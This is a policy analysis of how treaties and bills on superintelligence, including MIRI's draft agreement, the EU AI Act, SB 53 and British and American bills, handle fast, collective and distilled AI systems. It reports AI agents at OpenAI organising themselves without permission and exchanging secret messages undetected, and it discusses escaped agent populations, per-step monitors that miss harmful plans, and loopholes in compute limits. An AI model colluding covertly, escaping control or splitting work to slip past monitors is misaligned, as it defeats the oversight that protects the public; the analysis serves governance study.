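| Quality | Speed or collective | Enough chips to run many copies, or to run them fast | No |

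Separate copies can easily become a collective, as OpenAI's agents did without permission in July 2026. Reaching quality superintelligence is harder, and Bostrom's claim would fail at that step if building a better mind required an idea that human-level minds could never have.

That seems unlikely, because human researchers of varying ability have been improving AI models for decades. AI research also has something like a checker, since a researcher can train a small model with a new method and test it. Repeated sampling therefore works fairly well for building a better mind, even where it fails on the problems that mind would solve. However, a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and a test can detect only the abilities its designers thought to measure.

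### Agents that do AI research

The most direct route to a better model is to have agents do the work of AI researchers. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time, three times as many as in the Navier–Stokes team.

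The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also measures who leads the work, not how fast the work goes. Under Amdahl's law, research would have become at most 35% faster if Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had continued at the old speed. Any larger gain would have to come from the work people still led, or from projects nobody would have attempted without agents.

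Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report from October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated parts of the work, but people remained involved.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), however, reports that Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on November 29. Faisal lists tasks such as designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run by itself. His statement is compatible with the earlier one if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if it improved particular models without speeding up research as a whole. He may also have described progress more generously in a newspaper interview than engineers would in a safety report.

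The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company and saw a lot of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

- On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.
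- METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.
- AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though the evaluators had unusually good access and Anthropic did not pay them. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times.

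Some commentators expect the acceleration to continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent this over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A trend that began in early 2026 is weak support for such precise dates, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

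Production is therefore already partly happening. Large numbers of agents are helping people build better models, and at Anthropic they are probably making those people much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It says the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But the legal problem does not depend on full autonomy. If agents and a hundred people can build a quality superintelligence together, a law that does not restrict the agents does not prevent it.

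### Distilling a group into one model

Distillation is a second way to turn numbers into quality. A developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that this adds abilities. A small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries, which reinforcement learning had not achieved.

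The teacher could also be a group. A developer could have thousands of agents work on difficult problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train one model to produce them directly. AlphaZero learned in a similar way. It searched many continuations before each move, then trained its neural network to predict the move the search chose. Each improved network made the next search better.

This can produce new capabilities only if the group can do more than any of its members. Suppose a proof has ten stages, and an agent has a 10% chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole proof then has a one in ten billion chance of success. If software can check each stage separately, a team needs an average of only 10 tries per stage, or 100 in all. The team can therefore produce proofs that a lone agent would practically never find.

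Now suppose the developer trains a new model on many such proofs, and its chance of getting each stage right rises to 50%. About one in a thousand attempts at all ten stages then succeeds. If the chance per stage rises to 90%, more than a third of attempts succeed. A team of these better models can tackle still harder problems, and their solutions supply the training data for the next model.

This hypothetical example is rather favourable to distillation, because it assumes that the student learns a general skill instead of memorising particular proofs, and that software can check each stage. Such checking is rarely possible outside mathematics and programming. If the agents all overlook the same thing, the student will probably overlook it too.

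Distillation also makes it harder to separate running AI from building it. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of growing inference compute on governance depends crucially on what the compute is used for. Companies may use it to give customers better answers, or as part of a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. The two uses could look very similar from outside. Ten thousand agents proving theorems for a customer use the same chips and software as ten thousand producing training data, and a company might use the same proofs for both purposes.

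### Why a ban on one form may only delay it

If the permitted forms can produce the prohibited one, a partial ban only delays it. Suppose a government bans quality superintelligence but lets companies run fast copies and large teams of AI systems without restriction. The companies can use these systems to keep finding cheaper training methods until somebody builds the prohibited system secretly, in another country, or in a way that falls outside the legal definition.

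In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make a nuclear weapon once it decided to. A country with a large uranium enrichment programme has a short breakout time even if it has no weapons. A company or state with millions of AI systems lawfully doing research would similarly have a short breakout time to quality superintelligence. If quality superintelligence were ten years away at the research pace of 2024 and 2025, doubling that pace would bring it within five years, and a tenfold increase would bring it within one.

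Delay can still be very valuable, since five years might be enough to develop better safety methods or negotiate a treaty. But the delay shrinks as the permitted systems improve, so legislators should not assume that a ban that would have caused a ten-year delay in 2025 will still do so in 2030.

Supporters of a partial ban can reasonably reply that a law could let companies use copies and teams for medicine, logistics or customer service, and prohibit only building a successor. The public would then keep most of the benefits of AI. Governments similarly accept nuclear power stations while prohibiting nuclear weapons. Only the step to quality superintelligence requires new training, and inspectors could look for large training runs because they occupy many chips for weeks.

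To write this rule, a legislator would first have to decide which research counts as building a successor. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the answer would determine how much research a ban covers. By Anthropic's figures, a ban on fully autonomous AI research would have affected none of the company's work in August 2026, while a ban on any AI involvement would have affected more than 90% of it. A rule that let AI help but not lead would fall between these extremes, but somebody would have to judge who was leading. Companies would have an incentive to appoint a human leader who approved whatever the agents proposed.

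Forbidden research would also be difficult to tell from permitted work. An agent that speeds up a database for a bank uses much the same skills as one that speeds up a training program. Close supervision is at least possible. Reuters reports that Anthropic screens every action on its internal platform before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. But a forbidden research project could consist entirely of harmless-looking steps, and a screen that judged them one at a time would probably miss it.

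Distillation creates a further gap because the agents do the most compute-intensive work while solving problems, which the law permits, and the final training may need much less compute than building a model from scratch. To close it, a law would have to control what companies may do with their agents' output, or restrict fine-tuning, which many ordinary businesses use to adapt models.

Permitted research would also make the forbidden step easier. If lawful work on AI efficiency each year halved the compute needed to train a dangerous model, the training run would need 1/32 as much compute after five years. A run that had once filled a large data centre might then fit in a building that inspectors had no reason to visit. A law could prevent this only by restricting research on methods as well as the training run.

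Finally, the reply assumes that owners keep control of the permitted systems. A legal duty not to build a successor applies to companies and their staff, so it would not restrain a population of agents that had escaped from its owner and found a supply of chips. Blocking the successor therefore makes most sense for human-level systems that people can still supervise. It offers much less protection if the permitted systems are speed or collective superintelligences, which might be able to build a successor even against their owners' wishes.

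## Limits on training and hardware, and what they leave permitted

A quality superintelligence needs new training, and training on that scale needs a great many chips. Governments can count both, so many of the laws and draft treaties on the most powerful AI rely on training compute. This approach works well against some routes to superintelligence but hardly at all against others.

### Why drafters count computation

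A law would ideally limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and limit training compute instead, because a developer can calculate it in advance. By the 6*PD* formula used earlier, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who sees the plans can check this figure before training starts.

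*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that compute is a reasonable stand-in for capability because regulators can measure and detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone who knows one can pass it on.

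A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "superhuman performance". Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

A limit on training does not control how a model is run afterwards. The danger of quality superintelligence is largely settled by the time training ends, because its power lies in its weights. The danger of the speed and collective forms also depends on how the model is run, since the same weights can run as one copy or as 500,000. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that existing rules regulate the trained model, although capability increasingly comes from how people run it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, at which a rule that counts only training leaves out about four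 fifths of the computation.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed input ceiling that anyone has proposed for superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would apply these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports its code, data and expected compute; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only whitelisted techniques |
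| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limits are otherwise strict. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI set the limit this low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms and partly because nobody knows where the danger begins.

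The rules on chips support the rules on training. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unregistered clusters are too slow for a prohibited training run.

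Running existing models would remain lawful. Scher, one of the drafters, summed up a possible rule as "no big AI training, but you're allowed to do inference" in a 2025 talk at FAR.AI Labs, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher thought this rule suited a world where nobody had trained a dangerous model yet, and said that the line between banned and permitted activity would have to move if somebody had.

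Scher and colleagues take the same view in the written draft. They write that governments must control inference as well as training once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running or could substantially automate AI development. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously meet that description. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. In an abstract in July 2026 conference proceedings, Scher and colleagues still describe the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but by their own reasoning, the permission to run existing models has become much harder to defend.

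### Research that the agreement leaves open

MIRI also wants to restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute. An earlier online version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VIII of that version restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models". Article II defines these methods to include architectures, training algorithms, data generation and much else, but excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

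Orchestration does not change a model's parameters. Anthropic organised 1,000 agents for its second Fermat project without altering any weights. On its face, the online version would let a laboratory spend years improving how it organises agents and use each improvement on models it may lawfully run. It would also permit much of the software that makes a model run faster, because that software leaves the parameters unchanged too.

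Without the exclusion, anyone who tested better ways to word a question might be doing restricted research. But its wording also exempts a company that learns to coordinate half a million agents.

Article VIII of MIRI's November 2025 version no longer uses the defined term. It restricts improvements in "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed. Orchestration is not a method for training either, so the new wording leaves much the same gap.

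In their notes, however, the drafters explain that the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference, as well as those used for pre-training and the post-training that follows it. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues warn that an invention making much better use of inference could seriously threaten the agreement. If the notes were binding, the ban would probably cover much orchestration research. But anyone interpreting a treaty normally starts with the ordinary meaning of its articles, and a company's lawyers would certainly do so.

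Both versions still permit some work that could produce better orchestration. The later one explicitly encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A platform that coordinates 10,000 agents searching for drugs could, with few changes, coordinate them for almost any other task.

### Clauses that narrow the gap

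Other parts of the agreement would restrain speed and collective superintelligence to some extent:

- Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into ways of making them. Operators could still speed up models with better software, but they would have to rely mostly on today's chip designs.
- In the November version, Article VI lets the governing council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Fewer chips mean fewer copies. However, the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could already run tens of millions of copies or more, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier.
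- Article VII lets the technical body restrict the FLOP/s and memory bandwidth of monitored chips. Halving the bandwidth could roughly halve a copy's top speed.
- The technical body can propose changes to the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency its head can change them at once, for up to 30 days, so the agreement could reach orchestration without a new treaty.

The power to slow chips down is weaker than it looks, because Article VII ties it to helping inspectors distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training or other prohibited workloads. An operator running lawful inference could object that inspectors had no authority to slow it just to make it slower.

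Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". If a company spread a team of agents over 100 small sites, the sites would form a single cluster, which the company would have to register. Separate copies at the same sites would not count together unless the connections were fast. The rule treats a collective more strictly than the speed form, but it only requires registration and monitoring.

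Inspectors would also have trouble noticing that distant agents were cooperating. OpenAI's agents generated about 130 billion tokens in the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes project. At four bytes per token, sending every token across a network once would use an average of 13 megabits per second, roughly two thousand times less than 25 gigabits per second. Training needs far more bandwidth, since two groups of chips jointly training a model with 100 billion parameters may have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after each step. At 25 gigabits per second, each exchange would take about a minute. Scher therefore proposes limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they can run models but not train large ones together. A collective could work almost normally under such a limit.

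MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account from May 2026, keeps all the training and chip thresholds and quotes the newer wording on research. It describes monitoring as a way to confirm that chips do not perform prohibited "training or research", whereas the article mentions only large-scale training as an example. This reading would be a real help against production. A company could run thousands of agents, but it would be using its chips unlawfully if it set them to work on better training methods. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on as well as how much computation they used. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

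### What 16 chips can run

The threshold for registration suits training better than it suits inference. Sixteen H100-equivalents can perform 16 × 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Suppose they run a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those that it uses for each token. One token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the chips achieve 30% of their rated speed, they generate

0.3 × (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = about 24,000 tokens per second,

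which is enough for 2,400 copies at 10 tokens per second. By the token counts from METR's software tasks, it would do the work of about 90 to 860 people. Either way, a business could run a sizeable workforce, day and night, on hardware it need not register. The same hardware would need two years to reach the ceiling on training.

In practice, the chips would probably run short of memory before reaching 2,400 copies. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. If the model has no parameters beyond the active ones, and each takes two bytes, the weights fill 200 gigabytes and leave 1,080 for the copies. Each copy has to store a record of the text it has processed. The size of this record varies a lot between models, but 100 kilobytes per token is plausible. With 2,400 copies, each would have room for 4,500 tokens, which it would fill with its own output in seven and a half minutes at human speed.

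An agent on a long project might need 100,000 tokens of history, which would take up 10 gigabytes, so only 108 such agents would fit. Reading the full memory for every token would limit each agent to the 41 tokens per second calculated earlier, so total output would fall from 24,000 tokens per second to about 4,400. A model with a trillion total parameters, stored at one byte each, would leave room for only 28 such agents.

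A buyer could avoid much of this problem by choosing different chips, because the definition of an H100-equivalent counts only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, performs about 148 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so 107 of them come to just under 16 H100-equivalents. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so together they have eight times as much as 16 H100s and could hold about 1,000 of the long-running agents. Scher and colleagues knew that their unit ignored memory and judged that memory matters less than arithmetic speed for training, but it can easily matter more for running large numbers of agents.

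The agreement does not limit the number of small clusters either. About 210 of them could generate enough tokens for the 500,000 agents in the collective case, although the owner would have to register the chips because the agents cooperate. An operator may run as many copies of an existing model in a registered facility as the chips will support.

### Thresholds in Europe and California

The best-known compute thresholds already in law impose duties on developers but don't ban any models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers of models above that threshold must publish a safety framework, release a report with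 each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

Ansari compared the European threshold with a revoked American executive order, which also used 10²⁶, and with Britain's voluntary code. None of them imposed any obligation on inference. A developer's duties under the AI Act therefore begin at the same point whether the developer runs one copy of a model or half a million, though a conscientious risk assessment would presumably consider the number of copies.

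California's threshold has proved too high to catch many of the best models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The LessWrong user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the claim covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more.

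Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company regarded 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June (reported in Chinese by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also said that reliance on the higher figure had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That incident is one of the clearest examples yet of an unplanned collective. A threshold of 10²⁵ might have brought the model within the law, but the number of agents would still not have counted towards it.

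### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024, according to which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of *R* after

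log *R* / log *g* years.

For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the difference between the two estimates is large:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |

At the faster rate, someone in early 2032 could train the equivalent of a late-2026 10²⁶ FLOP model in about a week, using 16 H100s that nobody had to register. It is very uncertain whether the trend can continue that long, and it may not be smooth. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold.

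MIRI's research ban is meant to stop this decline. The higher estimate makes the ban more important and its failure more serious, because a few years of secret or tolerated research could make the ceiling on training ineffective. The technical body could lower its thresholds in response, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection.

One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a developer could not escape such a limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks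 it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, reinforcement learning teaches models much of what makes them useful as agents, but it does not change pretraining loss. The loss is also the same whether the developer runs one copy or a million, so a limit on it would constrain quality superintelligence but not speed or collective superintelligence.

### Ord's argument about inference

Even if algorithms stopped improving, developers could get more from a model by letting it compute for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could break governance by training thresholds altogether. Ord suggests a rough rule for comparing the two kinds of compute, in which OOM stands for an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten:

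effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference on each task performs like a model trained with 10²⁴ ⁺ ²·⁸, or nearly 10²⁷, FLOP. MIRI would let anyone use at most 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, so a lawful model could perform, on some tasks, like one well above even California's threshold. A developer would not need to do this for every customer, since a few important tasks might be enough.

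One good reply is that, as Ord admits, many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and getting past such a plateau takes a lot of research. Another is that extra inference, like repeated sampling, works best where answers are easy to check.

More inference per task also means fewer tasks at a time. If each of 500,000 agents needed 100 times as much computation, the same chips could support only 5,000 of them. A developer therefore has to divide its chips between imitating a better model and running many agents.

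Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would also know about any cluster of chips big enough to multiply inference 10,000-fold on a large scale. This is a decent answer to the objection that inference would go unnoticed, but inspectors would still have no limit on inference to enforce. The European and Californian thresholds don't involve counting chips.

Scholars disagree about how much of the threshold approach can survive. Ansari's review describes several positions:

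- Sara Hooker thinks compute thresholds are short-sighted, because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable.
- Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or spend more on inference. Only the last needs no extra training at all.
- Another paper by Pistillo and colleagues defends thresholds as a practical device, provided that regulators also test capabilities and monitor models after release.
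- Erben and colleagues propose a method for defining, measuring and updating the European threshold, but leave inference as an open problem.

Ansari concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient. This seems right for a law that imposes duties, since a threshold spares small developers needless paperwork. An insufficient threshold is a bigger problem for a ban, which has failed if it misses a dangerous system. Under a reporting law, the same miss may mean that regulators learn about the system late.

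Ord considers a two-level fix in which the law would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also smaller models, perhaps from 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This would catch most modern reasoning models but would be more complicated. Ord's deeper objection is that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, while one that includes inference has to identify dangerous uses. The same weights could then become unlawful because someone had rented more chips to run them.

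Laboratories may also keep their most powerful systems for internal use. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a developer deploys a model, which could leave a large internal AI workforce unsupervised. But Ansari cites a later analysis by Pistillo, which found that the Act applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out what that means for inference. Internal use matters a great deal for collectives because a company that wants 500,000 AI researchers has no reason to offer them to the public.

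### The three cases under each text

To apply these texts to the three test cases, suppose the human-level model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The speed and collective cases need no further training. The company could reach the quality case either by training a new model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP or by distilling the work of its agents into the model it already has.

Distillation can require little compute. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 130 billion tokens, as many as the Navier–Stokes agents generated, would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, just below MIRI's limit for further training of older models. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts an AI's parameters, so it would probably exclude the computation the agents used to generate the tokens. The preamble to the AI Act does include computation used to generate training data, but here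 that computation adds only about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Text | Speed case | Collective case | Quality case by new training | Quality case by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement, in force before the human-level model exists | Impossible without unlawful training | Impossible without unlawful training | Unlawful | Impossible without unlawful training |
| MIRI's agreement, in force afterwards | Lawful in registered facilities | Lawful in registered facilities | Unlawful | Lawful only with inspectors' approval and whitelisted techniques |
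| EU AI Act | Lawful, with duties | Lawful, with duties | Lawful, with duties | Lawful, with duties |
| California's SB 53 | Lawful, no duties for this model | Lawful, no duties for this model | Lawful, with duties | Lawful, no duties for this model |

The entries for MIRI's agreement are based only on its limits on training and chips. Article I separately forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Half a million coordinated agents might meet that definition if a tribunal treated them as one AI. That definition would be harder to apply to 10,000 copies that work separately.

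The date on which MIRI's agreement takes effect therefore matters more than the exact thresholds. If it takes effect before anyone has trained a human-level model, the ceiling on training blocks all three forms of superintelligence for as long as the research ban holds. If it takes effect even a month after that, inspectors could stop a laboratory from training a successor model but not from running 500,000 agents in a declared facility.

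## Limits on capability and effect, and what counts as one AI system

A limit on capability might stop a company from running half a million copies of a model it already has, which a limit on training cannot do. But the law then has to state how much capability is too much and define "a system". The British and American bills set the capability limit very differently, and neither clearly defines "a system".

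### The British bill and power over the state

ControlAI drafted the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft dates from May 2026 and Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, so some wording may have changed. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law News points out that these very rarely become law.

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The section does not compare machines with human minds.

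The draft therefore defines its limit by a system's effect and sets no numerical threshold. A prosecutor would have to show that a system could defeat certain institutions, but not whether it would do so by thinking better, thinking faster or having more members. In principle, this limit covers all three forms of superintelligence.

The draft is less clear about how much power a system needs to meet the definition. "Neutralise" suggests something close to a coup, but ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day with far less power. An AI that could hide a serious cyberattack from the intelligence services might therefore qualify. The draft also leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. And because the test depends on the strength of the state, a government could make a lawful system unlawful by neglecting its cyber defences.

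A ban that covers only systems able to threaten the authorities would not cover every quality superintelligence. It would exclude a machine that could settle every open question in pure mathematics but could not plan an attack or deceive anybody. That exclusion may be sensible, but it depends on knowing that the machine has no other abilities.

Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to its surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A team of agents fits this description well, but each agent in the team fits it too. The team adapts when, for example, one agent fails to prove a lemma and the lead agent splits it up and gives the parts to others, in a way nobody specified in advance.

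In the collective case, Section 2 supports two opposing arguments. A prosecutor would argue that the 500,000 agents together could overwhelm the country's defences. The company would reply that each agent is a separate AI system and that none could come close to doing so alone.

The drafters evidently considered this problem. Section 35 requires the Home Secretary to publish an annual report on international risks, which must cover the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" that could make precursor skills dangerous. But this only obliges a minister to report on aggregation. The wording might even help the company, whose lawyers could argue that Parliament knew how to mention aggregation and chose to leave it out of section 3.

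### Precursor skills and automated research

Since nobody wants to wait until a system can defeat the army, the draft also restricts precursors. It requires the Home Secretary to list four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

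A skill counts only if the system can use it independently, that is, without meaningful human control. People may still be involved, for example nominally or by carrying out the system's directions. A system that hired a courier to collect chemicals would still be acting independently.

The draft restricts any "material improvement" in these skills, as an expert in evaluating AI would judge it. Because the limit is on improvement rather than on the level of skill, it could apply to a weak model that became noticeably better at hacking but not to a strong model that stayed the same. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills, and watch for related abilities that might carry over. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding flaws in programs, so a strict Home Secretary could use these rules to stop most progress in general-purpose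 models.

The size of an improvement depends on what counts as one system. Suppose 500,000 agents can each earn £20 a day after costs. One agent could not buy much infrastructure with that, but together they would earn £10 million a day, enough to rent a very large number of chips. If the whole team is the system, orchestrating the agents has greatly improved a precursor skill, but if each agent is a separate system, nothing has improved, because nobody has changed any of them.

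The draft's ban on automated AI research depends less on what counts as one AI system. Section 6 describes the aim of enabling "AI systems", in the plural, to carry out AI research with material autonomy. One kind of work it names is to "manage, coordinate or execute end-to-end artificial intelligence research or engineering workflows", which is close to a description of orchestration. A company would break the law by setting either one very fast copy or a thousand agents to do such research.

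The ban closes much of the route by which permitted systems could produce a quality superintelligence. An individual who breaks it could go to prison for life, and a company could pay a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

However, AI systems have material autonomy only if they influence the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore lawfully run 30,000 research agents if its staff approved every stage in advance. Waiting for approval would slow the agents down, but how much depends on how "stage" is defined. If a stage lasts an hour, the rule would greatly slow fast systems. If it lasts a month, one approval could cover several years' worth of human work by a copy running at 50 times human speed.

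The draft sets no limit on computing power. Companies that supply AI chips or cloud computing could be required to record how much each customer receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. They would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law. These records could help the government find a large collective, but owning the chips to run one would remain legal.

### Reckless building and intentional running

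The draft treats building a superintelligence differently from running one. Section 7 makes it an offence to develop an ASI system, or help develop one, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. People act recklessly if there is a substantial risk and they either fail to consider it properly or go ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not.

The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. Ignoring the prescribed precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness. A developer could cite extra precautions in its defence, but only those meant to prevent a superintelligence from being built. A well-built containment facility would not count, since it is meant to manage the system once it exists.

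Under section 9, by contrast, deploying or operating an ASI system is an offence only if it is intentional. The distinction suits quality superintelligence much better than collectives, because collectives can become dangerous through how their owners run them.

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the gap. Agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that they sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If those agents had been powerful enough to meet section 3, OpenAI would have operated a superintelligence for nearly two weeks without intending to. A prosecutor would have to argue that careless supervision counts as recklessly "developing" one, and the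 draft does not define "developing".

### The American bill and the human standard

Sanders and Casar compare AI with people instead of with the state. Their early September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is an AI system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is AI systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. MIRI's treaty uses a similar test.

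The first definition had apparently become stricter by the time they introduced the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

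Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft such laws, stresses that a few words can substantially change what a regulation covers. The words "match or" in the first definition may be a good example. Suppose a model beats skilled people at 45 of 100 kinds of cognitive work, equals them at 35 and does worse at 20. It matches or exceeds people in most kinds of work (80), but exceeds them in fewer than half (45), so dropping "match or" from the definition would make the model legal.

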